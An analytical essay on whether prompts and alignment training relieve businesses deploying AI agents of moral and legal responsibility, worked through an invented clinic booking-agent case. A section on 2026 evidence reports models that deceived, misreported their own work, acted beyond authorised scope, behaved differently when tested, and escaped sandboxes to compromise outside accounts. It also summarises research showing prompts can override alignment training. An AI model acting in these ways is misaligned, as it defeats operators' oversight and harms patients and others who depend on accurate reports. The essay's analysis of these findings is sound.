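# Whether Prompts and Alignment Training Can Relieve the Operator of an AI System of Responsibility

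## The question, the parties and what responsibility means

Operator responsibility is the responsibility that a person or organisation bears for the actions of an AI system they have chosen to use. It is a topic in both ethics and law, and it has become a practical one because businesses now give systems built on language models (programs that produce text and commands in response to text) tasks with real consequences, such as changing bookings or editing customer records. Most of these businesses write instructions for the system and pick a model whose maker trained it to behave well, but neither precaution works every time. On one view, the business stays accountable for whatever these precautions fail to prevent, since it chose to use the system anyway. Others hold that a careful business has done all anyone can ask of it, that the model's maker takes on part of the responsibility, or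 that the system acts so independently that nobody is responsible.

People who hold these views often misunderstand one another, because "responsibility" can mean having a duty, being to blame, having to explain or having to pay damages.

### The developer, the operator and the user

The *developer* trains and supplies the model. It decides what behaviour to train for, how much to test, when to release the model and what to tell customers about the model's failures. The *operator* is the person or organisation that puts an AI system to work on a task. It decides whether to use AI for that task, what instructions to write, which accounts and data the system can reach, and how closely anyone watches it. The *user* is whoever converses with the system, such as a customer with a question, and decides what to ask and what to reveal. One organisation can fill more than one of these roles. For example,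 a developer that runs its own public chatbot is also its operator.

The labels change from document to document, which causes confusion. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, calls an operator a "developer", meaning a customer who builds on those models. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, the equivalent document for the Claude models, calls that customer an "operator". The European Union's AI Act uses both "deployer" and "operator". According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a "deployer" is anyone "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal and non-professional purposes, while "operator" also covers importers, distributors and the companies that build the systems. Yesiltuna (2026), who traces the drafting of the Act, cites another wording that called the deployer a "user".

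The Act's term "provider" covers anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name. A business that builds its own booking agent around a bought-in model may therefore be both provider and deployer. The *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025), a questionnaire for organisations unsure of their duties, instructs anyone who matches several definitions to go through the questions once for each.

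Much of a system's safety depends on the operator's decisions. *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan co-wrote, argues that safety depends largely on where someone deploys a model, so nobody can settle it by examining the model alone. The essay is mainly about deliberate misuse, and Narayanan and his co-author expect the argument to hold less strongly for accidents, but it still seems right for accidents with bookings and records. A model that misreads one message in several thousand does little damage when it drafts birthday greetings and much more when it runs a hospital diary, and the operator knows which of these it has set up.

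### Prompts, alignment training and hard limits

A *safeguard* is any measure that lowers the chance or the size of harm. The easiest to add is a *prompt*: written instructions that the model receives when someone uses it. The operator's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, are written in ordinary sentences and accompany every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, quotes one from Anthropic about people who ask for plain formatting: "Claude should always format its responses without these things as requested". An operator can add or change such a line in a minute, but the model can misunderstand what it is told. In OpenAI's example, a user types "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files.

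*Alignment training* happens earlier, and the developer does it. It is meant to make a model tend to behave as its developer intends across all the prompts it will later receive. OpenAI and Anthropic both write down the behaviour they want and train towards it. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls its specification a target and gives several reasons why its released models fall short. Training can lag behind the latest revision, it can accidentally teach the wrong thing, and it can never cover every situation. A model may also give the right outputs in training for reasons that produce the wrong ones in new situations. Anthropic also concedes that AI training "is still far from perfect".

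Prompts and alignment training are not independent safeguards. A model follows the operator's prompt largely because its developer trained it to, so if that training fails in an unusual conversation, the prompt fails too. OpenAI, for instance, trains its models to rank the company's own rules first, the operator's prompt second and the user's requests third, and to give no authority to text that comes from a website or another program.

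A *hard limit* works differently, and the easiest way to see how is to follow one request through a system that can act:

1. The operator's application sends the model the system prompt, the user's message and a list of the tools available.
2. The model produces text. This may be a reply to the user or a command addressed to a tool, such as "cancel booking 4417".
3. Ordinary software receives the command and carries it out. The result goes back to the model, which continues.

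Prompts and alignment training both act on step 2, where they make a bad command less likely. A hard limit is a restriction enforced by software outside the model, such as denying an account permission to delete records. It acts on step 3 and stops the command whatever led the model to produce it. OpenAI's document gives the example of an operator who wants short answers. The operator can ask for them in the prompt or set a maximum number of tokens (the word fragments a model produces one at a time). The application, not the model, controls that maximum, so the answer cannot exceed it.

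Hard limits can fail too, because someone may configure them wrongly and because they block only what software can recognise. It is easy to enforce "never delete a record" this way, but nearly impossible to enforce "never give a customer bad advice". The risk that remains once all the chosen safeguards are in place is called *residual risk*, and there is nearly always some. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which is a sensible way to measure it because a rare failure can still do serious harm.

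### Four things called responsibility

Anthropic says it is "ultimately responsible for Claude". A few lines later it writes that operators, by accepting its usage policies, "take on responsibility for ensuring Claude is used appropriately within their platforms". Both statements can be true if they refer to different responsibilities.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have no settled way of dividing responsibility into parts. In one influential attempt, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to show how many things the word can mean. *Hart on Responsibility* lists his four senses: the responsibility that goes with a role, causal responsibility for an outcome, liability, and the capacities that make someone a responsible person. A slightly different division is more useful for judging an operator, because causation is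 often easy to establish, as when software has plainly deleted a file, and the harder disputes are about what people owed, and still owe, to those affected.

The *duty to take care* applies before anything has gone wrong. For an operator, it might include choosing a suitable system, testing it and watching how it performs.

*Blame* is the backward-looking judgement that someone acted wrongly and without excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, revised 2023) gives three conditions that most philosophical accounts share. The person must have had a causal connection to the outcome and some control over it, been able to know what might follow, and acted freely. An operator will often be asleep or elsewhere when its system does harm. Philosophers deal with such cases by what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of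 Moral Responsibility* calls "tracing". Someone who fails a condition at the moment of harm may still be to blame if they met it at a suitable earlier time, which for an operator could be when they switched the system on.

*Answerability* is the duty to explain what happened, respond to those harmed and put things right, whether or not one is to blame. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, shows why this duty should be distinguished from blame. In the 1980s the machine massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causes included software errors, inadequate testing, inflated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports, and the investigators Leveson and Turner found it hard to blame any single person. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The patients and their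 families still needed an explanation and a remedy. Organisations are often slow to offer either, perhaps because doing so sounds like admitting blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* observes that the phrase "holding responsible" is typically used where someone is already blaming someone.

*Liability* is a legal duty to pay compensation or suffer a penalty. Some legal rules impose it only on people who were at fault, but others impose it regardless of fault, so a person can be liable even if nobody would blame them.

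The example of a hired car shows how all four differ. Suppose a driver is well within the speed limit when a stone flies up from the road and cracks the windscreen. She has met her duty to take care and doesn't deserve blame. She still has to report the damage and explain how it happened, and the hire agreement may well make her pay for the glass. Now suppose another driver reads messages at the wheel all the way home and hits nothing. He has breached his duty and deserves blame, but he has no damage to explain or pay for.

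These distinctions also help with the *responsibility gap*, a term for harms where it seems that someone should be responsible but no one meets the conditions. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) argues that when an automated system makes a bad decision, the tempting candidates are the institution that deployed it and the team that built it, but it is hard to make a clear case against either. This is partly because responsibility is usually thought to require control and knowledge. Those are conditions for blame, and whether a gap in blame also leaves a gap in answerability or liability is a separate question. Writers who speak of "the" gap can confuse the three.

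### Four things "shift" can mean

Safeguards enter the argument through the claim that they shift responsibility away from the operator. That verb is as slippery as the noun.

It may mean that the operator has *discharged* a duty by doing what it required. The driver with the cracked windscreen discharged her duty to drive carefully, and nobody else had to take it on.

Relieving the operator of responsibility may mean only that the operator deserves less blame. Pomona College's *Philosophy 34*, a set of course notes, explains that on Hart's account an excuse points to some special difficulty in complying, such as ignorance of what one was doing, but the act was still wrong. A justification, such as self-defence, means that the act was not wrong. An operator who wrote a clear prompt but never checked whether it worked might have a partial excuse without having discharged any responsibility.

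Or the speaker may have a second party in mind. Responsibility is *shared* when two parties each hold some of it, as when a hire company skips a brake inspection and the customer then drives too fast. It is *transferred* when one party stops holding it and another starts, as when the customer hands the keys to a friend, who then has the duty to drive carefully. A transfer can cover only part of a party's responsibility. An insurer may pay for the windscreen without taking on the job of explaining to the hire company how the stone hit it.

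Anyone who claims that a safeguard shifts responsibility needs to specify which kind of responsibility they mean and how the safeguard is supposed to change it. For example, a prompt might greatly reduce an operator's blame without changing their liability.

### An invented case: the clinic's booking agent

The following case and its figures are invented. A medical clinic uses an AI agent, a system that can take actions as well as converse, to handle 20,000 messages from patients a month. The agent can also move appointments. A developer trained and supplies the model. The clinic is the operator because it chose the task, wrote the prompt and gave the agent access to the booking software. The patients are the users. In the prompt, the clinic instructs the agent never to cancel an urgent appointment.

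The agent breaks that instruction once in every 5,000 messages, and each failure costs a patient 3,000 dollars on average. With about four failures a month, patients lose an average of 12,000 dollars a month, or 60 cents for each message handled. It is equally accurate to say that 99.98 per cent of messages pass without this failure, but that leaves a rather different impression. The rate is also calculated over all messages, including those unrelated to urgent appointments, so the agent fails more often than once in 5,000 among the messages where the instruction matters.

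Nothing outside the model prevents these cancellations. The clinic could ask for a hard limit that makes the booking software reject any command from the agent to cancel an appointment marked urgent. This would protect only marked appointments, so if a receptionist forgot to mark an urgent one, the software would let the agent cancel it. The facts do not establish whether the clinic knew the failure rate when it switched the agent on, what the developer had told it, or what their contract contains.

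Suppose that a patient who has lost an urgent appointment complains, and the clinic's manager replies, "We told it never to do that." She may mean that the clinic did everything it ought to have done, or that people should go easier on it. She may mean that the developer is partly responsible for a model that ignores a plain instruction, or that the patient should take the complaint to the developer and leave the clinic out of it. The same sentence of the prompt has to support each of these replies, and it may support some much better than others. Someone who has to judge the case will need to answer these questions, in roughly this order:

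1. How reliably do prompts and alignment training prevent this kind of harm, and how much residual risk did the clinic accept by relying on them?
2. If the clinic took reasonable precautions, has it discharged its moral duty, and does it still owe the patient anything?
3. Does the agent's autonomy excuse the clinic, or can the agent itself carry any of the responsibility?
4. What part belongs to the developer, and does the developer's part make the clinic's any smaller?
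5. If the patient sues for negligence, do the clinic's precautions defeat the claim?
6. Does any rule of law make the clinic pay however careful it was?
7. Has a statute or a contract moved the liability to someone else, and does that bind the patient or only the companies that signed?

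## How reliably prompts and alignment training prevent harm

A language model does not handle instructions the way the clinic's booking software handles permissions. Even if the clinic clearly tells the agent never to do something, the agent may still do it, and patients can lose four appointments a month. Having given the instruction therefore settles less about the clinic's responsibility than it would if the agent treated instructions as permissions.

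### How prompts and training act on a model

A language model writes one token at a time, computing the probability of every possible next token from all the text so far. The software around it then picks one, usually with some randomness. The text so far includes the clinic's prompt, the patient's message, the earlier exchanges and whatever the booking software has sent back, and all of it affects the probabilities. Suppose a patient with an urgent appointment writes, "Thursday's no good now, forget it." That message alone would make a cancellation quite likely, but the clinic's prompt makes one unlikely and nearly always has the stronger influence. Occasionally it doesn't, perhaps because the conversation has run long, or because the record describes the appointment in words that the model doesn't connect with "urgent".

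Alignment training changes the same probabilities by adjusting the numbers inside the model, so that the behaviour the developer wants becomes more probable in many situations at once. The effect has to carry over to conversations unlike any in the training. An article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, argues that both the model's reliance on probabilities and the need to generalise limit how consistently it can follow instructions, and that neither has a simple fix.

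The same article describes two ways a model can be "99 per cent reliable". It may give the right answer in 99 of every 100 runs of the same prompt, or it may always answer correctly for 99 of 100 phrasings of a question and always answer wrongly for the other one. An operator can reduce random failures by making the software always pick the most probable token. That does not fix a phrasing the model always gets wrong, and a tester who never tries that phrasing will not see the failure.

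This can happen even when no one attacks the system. ACM Queue gives the example of a customer-service model that receives an internal price list to calculate a discount, then includes the whole list in its email to the customer.

### What the impossibility results prove

A probability can be so small that nobody needs to worry about it, so it matters whether training can bring the probability of bad behaviour down to zero, and what follows if it can't. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, study this mathematically. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text:

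P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₋ is a component that behaves badly in a particular respect, P₊ is one that behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. In these terms, alignment training makes α small. Each sentence gets a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good), and the model's behaviour is the average score of the sentences it produces.

Their main theorem is that if α is above zero at all, some prompt exists that drags the whole model down to within any chosen margin, ε, of the bad component's level. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

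(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The quantity β measures how easy it is to tell the two components' text apart. Since α appears only inside a logarithm, making the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer adds just 6.9/β sentences to the prompt. Wolf and colleagues used experiments on Meta's Llama models to estimate plausible values of 18 to 30 for log 1/α and 5 to 20 for β. For a margin of 0.1, those values give prompts of one to seven sentences.

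Further theorems cover measures that an operator might add, none of which guarantees good behaviour. A standing prompt helps, but the text needed to overcome it grows only in proportion to the prompt's length, and in an experiment with Llama 2 an aligning prompt delayed the breakdown by about one sentence. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies become part of the text and make the model harder to push into bad behaviour. Generating several replies and keeping the best adds very little. Based on their experiments, Wolf and colleagues also conjecture that training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out on purpose.

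The theorems depend on some substantial assumptions. They assume that the model divides into distinguishable good and bad components. Nobody knows how to extract such components from a real model, so the experiments used separately trained stand-ins. The theorems also assume that the model's internals stay fixed while it runs, so they don't cover methods that intervene in them. Most importantly for the clinic, someone has to supply the prompt. The theorem establishes that a bad prompt exists, but not how often a patient who wants to move a blood test will happen to type it. It would hold equally for an agent that cancels an urgent appointment once in 5,000 messages and for one that does so once in five billion. It does undermine the claim that a developer who has made a behaviour rare has made it impossible.

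An operator also can't always prevent harm by adding a filter, a second program that screens the messages going in or the replies coming out. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, there are harmful prompts that no filter can tell from innocent ones if the filter runs much faster than the model. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic method of keeping a message unreadable until a set amount of computation has been done, which the model can do and the filter can't. The paper proves a similar result for outgoing replies in settings where it is hard to judge whether an answer is harmful, and this result covers even filters with more computing power than the model. Its example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

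These proofs depend on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and on specially constructed models that Ball and colleagues admit behave in a contrived way. They argue that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before, as in 2016, when a thief used a flaw that had looked purely theoretical to steal more than 60 million dollars from a program on the Ethereum blockchain. That seems a good reason for anyone who faces determined attackers to distrust filters. It is a much weaker reason for the clinic, because Ball and colleagues also point out that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise, as it is in a command to cancel an appointment marked urgent. The proofs matter most for harms that are harder to recognise, such as bad medical advice, which hard limits also handle poorly.

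Alignment training is much more reliable in ordinary use than against skilled attackers. In the 2023 essay *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar argue that it made chatbots fit for public use. Earlier models could produce offensive stereotypes in response to a few harmless words, and training largely stopped this for people who weren't trying to cause it. In their view, it hardly matters that skilled attackers can defeat the training, since it was never a workable defence against them.

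However, they doubt that a purely technical approach is enough for the more serious accidents that autonomous agents might cause, and this exception covers the clinic. They compare alignment training to the moderation of social media posts when a system's individual failures do little damage, but say it should not be the main line of defence when a single failure can be irreversible. A chatbot that explains the clinic's opening hours is the first kind of system, while an agent that can write to the appointment diary is closer to the second.

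### An experiment on instructions and guardrails

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments that measured how much the wording of an instruction matters. The early ones tested the people giving the instructions. Participants saw ten die rolls and received one US cent for each point reported, so reporting a six every time earned the maximum of 60 cents. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had to delegate the reporting to a simple program, and the researchers varied how these participants could instruct it.

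About 95 per cent of participants who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Of those who had to write explicit rules, such as "if the roll is 2, report 2", about 75 per cent asked for honest reports. About half of those who chose example data for the program to learn from did the same. Of those who only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 per cent chose full accuracy. In a second study, people could decide whether to delegate, and the figures for those who delegated were similar.

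These percentages measure people's honesty, since the programs carried out what their users had chosen. Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions let people obtain a dishonest result without having to ask for it. An operator who tells a sales agent to maximise revenue without saying how is in a similar position, which is relevant to blame. The clinic's manager is in a different position because her instruction said plainly what the agent must not do.

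The researchers then tested language models. They had 390 people write instructions in ordinary English and recruited another 975 to act as human agents, who earned a bonus for following the instructions. Human and machine agents nearly always followed honest instructions, but they differed on instructions to cheat as much as possible. According to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the work, human agents complied with 42 per cent of these instructions and OpenAI's GPT-4 with 93 per cent. In a later round with four models, Llama 3.3 complied with 79 per cent, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 98 per cent each.

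The researchers next tested guardrails, the part of the study closest to the clinic's prompt. They tried three wordings: a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting a die roll is a form of dishonesty, and a flat prohibition, "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". They tested each wording in two places, the system prompt and the end of the user's message, which made six combinations.

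GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating under all six prompts. The three newer models still cheated in most cases under five of them, and stopped in most cases only under the flat prohibition at the end of the user's message. Köbis and colleagues are not sure why, but suggest that developers may have put more weight on pleasing users when training the newer models.

They repeated the experiment with a task in which people earned money and then declared it for a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. The models cheated less, perhaps because tax evasion is a more familiar wrong than misreporting dice, but without guardrails all four still usually complied with requests to declare nothing. The flat prohibition in the user's message again worked best. The specific reminder had no detectable effect when it was in the system prompt.

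All four models have since been superseded, so the percentages do not describe what a business would install today. The more basic problem with applying them to the clinic is that the guardrail in the experiment had to overcome a user who was asking for the opposite. The clinic's patients mostly want to keep their urgent appointments, which makes its prompt easier to follow. A failure rate of 1 in 5,000 at the clinic is therefore compatible with 98 per cent compliance in the dice game.

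The comparison between the guardrails is more useful. It suggests that an operator who writes "act responsibly and put patients first" does much less to prevent harm than one who names the forbidden action. It also suggests that the system prompt, where operators normally put their rules, may be a less effective place for them than the incoming message. The clinic's application could automatically attach the prohibition to each incoming message, as the researchers' software did, and the clinic could then test whether this helps with its own model.

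Specific prohibitions only cover actions that someone thought to forbid in advance. The clinic forbade the agent to cancel urgent appointments. The agent could still postpone one by six weeks without breaking any instruction, which would be hardly better for the patient than a cancellation.

### The evidence from 2026

Later models probably do stay within their instructions more reliably in some respects, but OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra shows that the improvement isn't automatic. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it in late September after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, sometimes described its own actions inaccurately, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head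 of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

The cause may lie partly in the persistence that makes agents useful. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the same model had got better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", stopping before the job is finished. Jain said it is difficult to balance keeping an agent inside its permitted scope with letting it push through obstacles. For example, a booking agent must keep trying when the diary is full to be useful, but it may then cancel somebody else's appointment to free a slot.

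The inaccurate reporting matters as much to an operator as the overstepping. If the clinic counts failures from the agent's own summaries, and those summaries omit some, its estimate will be too low. Two models that OpenAI did release also had this problem. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes their system card (the safety report that comes with a release). Both performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". A clinic would do better to count cancellations in the booking software's log, which the model doesn't write.

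Failures have also occurred in the developer's own operations. Digital Trends describes an OpenAI agent that got through a gap in the company's network restrictions, after which OpenAI stopped the training run and paused similar work. In an earlier and larger incident, agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation while trying to complete their assignment, compromised outside accounts and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was both developer and operator in these cases and had far more control over the models than any customer would. But these failures arose in training and evaluation rather than in a customer's business, so they are weak evidence of how often a booking agent will misbehave.

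OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out a layered approach that combines alignment with sandboxes (closed environments for running a model), safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. A customer who relies only on the model's training and a prompt has fewer protections than OpenAI does.

Neither of the news reports on GPT-6.1 Astra gives a failure rate, and even a precise rate from a developer's tests would not be the failure rate in the clinic. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) expresses the reason as B = f(M, S, C), where deployed behaviour (B) depends on the model (M), the prompt, memory, tools and interface around it (S), and the context in which people use it (C). The paper gives the hypothetical example of two medical systems built on the same model.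 One answers a question about a drug interaction immediately, while the other must first ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies.

They also ran an experiment that scored 180 transcripts, from three leading models in four set-ups, on how easily users could verify the answers. One set-up, a prompt asking the model to help users check its answers, raised one model to the top score and had no measurable effect on another. This is only indirect evidence about whether prompts prevent forbidden actions. But since the prompt's effect depended on the model, the clinic can't assume that its instruction will work as well after the developer replaces the underlying model.

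### The arithmetic of repeated use

The clinic's own failure rate is therefore the figure that matters. With four failures expected a month, the chance of at least one in a given month is 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^20,000, or about 98 per cent. The clinic reaches an even chance of its first failure after roughly 3,500 messages, or a little over five days. It would see eight or more failures in about one month in twenty.

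A manager who knows these figures can be nearly certain that some patient will lose an urgent appointment next month, even though she can't predict which one. That near certainty is relevant both to whether she is to blame and to whether the harm was legally foreseeable.

The table shows how the position changes with the failure rate. The last column gives the number of tests the clinic would need to run without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is below the rate in the first column.

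| Failure rate | Expected failures a month | Chance of at least one in a month | Chance of at least one in a year | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 40 | over 99% | over 99% | 1,500 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 4 | 98% | over 99% | 15,000 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.4 | 33% | 99% | 150,000 |
| 1 in 500,000 | 0.04 | 4% | 38% | 1.5 million |

An agent ten times as reliable as the clinic's would be well worth having, because most of the patients who now lose appointments would keep them. It would still almost certainly lose at least one patient's appointment within the year.

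The testing figures come from the same formula. An agent with a failure rate of 1 in 5,000 messages passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − 1/5,000)^n. That probability drops below 5 per cent when n reaches about 15,000, so a failure-free run of that length is good evidence that the true rate is lower. A single failure raises the requirement to about 23,700 tests. Even an agent with half that failure rate, 1 in 10,000, would complete 15,000 tests without a failure only 22 per cent of the time.

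Few small businesses test on a scale close to this. Suppose the clinic had tried 500 messages before launch and seen no failures. An agent that fails once in 5,000 messages would pass that test nine times out of ten. At the same 95 per cent confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 167, or about 120 lost appointments a month.

The clinic can get by with fewer tests if it tests only the kind of message where a failure is dangerous. If one message in twenty concerns an urgent appointment, all four monthly failures fall among 1,000 messages, a rate of 1 in 250. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 250 takes about 750 tests without a failure, which a receptionist could run in a few weeks using a spreadsheet.

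These calculations assume that every message carries the same chance of failure, that one failure doesn't make another more likely, and that the tests resemble the messages patients send. Each of these assumptions sometimes fails in real use. Fifteen thousand tests that are slight variations on a hundred scenarios provide much less evidence than fifteen thousand independent tests would, particularly if the model fails on certain phrasings every time. The developer may update the model, so that last month's tests describe a version the clinic no longer uses. If a doctor falls ill, dozens of patients may write in on the same morning about the same awkward change.

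Clustering like this can change how failures are spread over time even if the average stays at 4 a month. If failures always came in batches of four, with an average of one batch a month, the chance of at least one failure in a month would fall from 98 to 63 per cent. More than a third of months would have no failures, and after two such months in a row a manager might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the problem had gone away.

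Tests can also mislead because the model behaves differently in them. OpenAI's system card, as quoted by thezvi, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra had. If a model is more careful when a message looks like a test, more tests of the same kind won't correct the error. Test messages copied from real conversations, with the names removed, should reduce the problem, as should continuing to check the booking log after launch.

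How much another safeguard helps the clinic also depends on whether its failures are independent of the agent's. Suppose the clinic installs the hard limit on appointments marked urgent, and receptionists forget the mark on one urgent appointment in twenty. If forgetting the mark has nothing to do with the agent's mistakes, failures fall from 4 a month to 0.2, the average loss to patients falls from 12,000 dollars to 600, and the chance of at least one failure in a month drops to 18 per cent. But receptionists may be most likely to forget the mark when a record is unclear, and unclear records may also be the ones the agent misreads. In that case, more than one failure in twenty will get past the limit.

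## Whether taking precautions discharges a moral duty

Even with a hard limit on marked appointments, the clinic could expect to lose an urgent appointment about once every five months. A manager who had installed the limit, tested the agent and kept checking the booking log could fairly claim to have been careful. The patient who lost the appointment would take little comfort in that, and might still expect the clinic to do something about it.

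### The argument in premises

The argument that an operator stays responsible, whatever safeguards it chose, goes like this:

1. Every prompt and every form of alignment training can fail.
2. The operator knows this, or should know it.
3. The operator could have declined to use the system, or done the task by other means.
4. Whoever knowingly imposes a risk on other people answers for the harm when the risk materialises.
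5. So the operator answers for the harm its system does despite the safeguards.

The first premise is true, but it establishes little by itself because it is also true of brakes, vaccines and receptionists. It matters at the clinic because the agent handles so many messages.

The second premise matters because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, we tend to excuse people who could not have known what their actions might lead to. The clinic's manager may not have known the failure rate, but she could easily have found out that models sometimes disregard instructions, since the companies that train them publish this. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* classes a decision as one "under uncertainty" if the person making it is not fully convinced that the risk estimates are accurate. A manager who launches an agent without knowing whether it fails once in 500 messages or once in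 50,000 is making such a decision. Her ignorance is a poor excuse if a few weeks of testing would have reduced it.

The third premise usually holds too. Receptionists can answer messages, and patients can move appointments with a simple web form. A remote clinic that can't hire anyone may have no other way to answer its patients, but it can still choose what the agent is allowed to do.

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise, because "answers for" could mean either that the operator is to blame for the harm or that it must explain the harm and put it right.

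### The careful surgeon

Suppose an operation damages a nerve in one patient in a hundred, even when the surgeon makes no mistakes. A surgeon explains this to a patient, who agrees to the operation because the untreated condition is much worse. The surgeon makes no mistakes, but the operation damages the nerve anyway. She knew the risk, she imposed it and she could have declined to operate. If the fourth premise is about blame, it implies that she is to blame for the injury.

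This reading can't be right, because it would make most surgeons blameworthy simply for working long enough. A surgeon who performs the operation a hundred times has a 63 per cent chance of injuring at least one patient. The only sure way to avoid blame would be to refuse to operate, which would leave the patients worse off.

Many people read the argument about AI as a claim about blame and object that it demands a perfection no human precaution achieves. The objection succeeds against that claim, because ordinary moral judgement depends on how large a risk is and what justifies it. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* notes that most people think it unacceptable to drive in a way that has a 1 in 10 chance of running over a pedestrian, but acceptable if the chance is 1 in a billion. A rule that blamed both drivers for any resulting accident would ignore this difference in risk, which is what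 people care about most.

The premise is far more plausible as a claim about answerability. Even though the patient signed a consent form, the surgeon owes him a visit the next morning, an honest account of what happened, treatment for the nerve and some effort to find out whether her technique contributed. She can owe him these things without having done anything wrong. They also don't require her to be perfect, because they only settle who has to deal with the results of imperfection. The clinic already accepts the same rule for its staff. When a receptionist cancels the wrong appointment, the clinic apologises and finds another slot, and nobody concludes that its receptionists must be infallible.

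However, the surgeon probably doesn't owe her patient his lost wages, because he knew the odds, accepted the risk and stood to gain from the operation. Someone who neither agreed to a risk nor benefited from it has a much stronger claim to full compensation. The fourth premise therefore needs a qualification. An operator always has to respond when a risk it imposed causes harm, but how much it has to repair depends on whether the people harmed knew the risk, accepted it and stood to gain from it. Whether the operator is also to blame depends on whether it should have imposed the risk.

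### When it is permissible to put other people at risk

Professional risk analysis usually multiplies the probability of each harm by its severity, adds up the results and compares the sum with the total benefits. The clinic's figure of 60 cents a message comes from the first part of this method. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues in *Seven Myths of Risk* that the method goes wrong because it ignores who bears the risks and who enjoys the benefits. In his example, a polluting factory in Sweden may bring the country economic benefits that exceed the total risk to health, but the people living next to it bear all of that risk and receive only a small share of the benefits.

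Hansson proposes that everyone has a prima facie right (one that holds unless something overrides it) not to have others expose them to a risk of harm to their health or property. He thinks only the interests of the exposed person should override this right, except in unusual cases. His approach requires sufficient reasons for exposing a particular person to a risk, whereas traditional analysis requires sufficient reasons for accepting the risk.

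If all the failures at the clinic fall among the 5% of messages that concern urgent appointments, the average loss is 12 dollars for each of those messages and nothing for the rest. The figure of 60 cents spreads that loss over thousands of people who only wanted to know the opening hours. Ms Smith has an urgent heart appointment on Thursday and has written to ask whether she can come an hour later. The clinic needs to be able to justify exposing her to a 1 in 250 chance of losing that appointment.

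One consideration is who benefits. Ms Smith can get a reply at eleven at night without waiting on the phone, and the clinic spends less on wages. Suppose the clinic saves 8,000 dollars a month this way, while a few unlucky patients together lose 12,000. The clinic would then be better off only because those patients were paying for the change, and paying more than it saved.

Whether Ms Smith consented also matters. A notice that says "You are talking to an automated assistant" tells her that the agent exists, but not that it sometimes cancels urgent appointments. Even a notice that disclosed this would mean little if the agent were the only way to reach the clinic. It would count for more if she could easily phone a receptionist instead.

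The clinic's case is weakest on the question of alternatives. The hard limit would prevent 95 per cent of the failures, as long as the receptionists' lapses are unrelated to the agent's errors, and Ms Smith would lose nothing she values about the agent. Even if a programmer charged 5,000 dollars to install it, it would save patients more than twice that in the first month. It is hard to see how the clinic could justify to her the additional risk of doing without it.

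The manager might reply that receptionists make mistakes too. Suppose they used to lose six urgent appointments a month, so that switching to the agent reduced each patient's chance of losing one. That would be a good reason for the switch, and she could give it to Ms Smith directly. But it wouldn't justify omitting the limit, because the clinic could have used the agent with the limit.

Contractualists arrive at similar questions from a different principle. On the best-known version, T. M. Scanlon's, an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that someone could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare individuals' complaints one at a time instead of adding them together, so a thousand people's small conveniences can't outweigh one person's grave loss through numbers alone.

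Risk creates a difficulty for this view because a person's complaint looks very different before and after the harm. Beforehand, Ms Smith can complain only of a small chance of a loss, and she gets some convenience in return. Afterwards, she has lost an average of 3,000 dollars so that other people could avoid a phone call. If contractualists assess complaints after the harm, they seem to forbid roads and vaccination programmes, which are sure to harm someone seriously eventually. If they assess complaints beforehand, they may permit too much, because an operator can make almost any individual's risk look trivial by spreading it over enough people.

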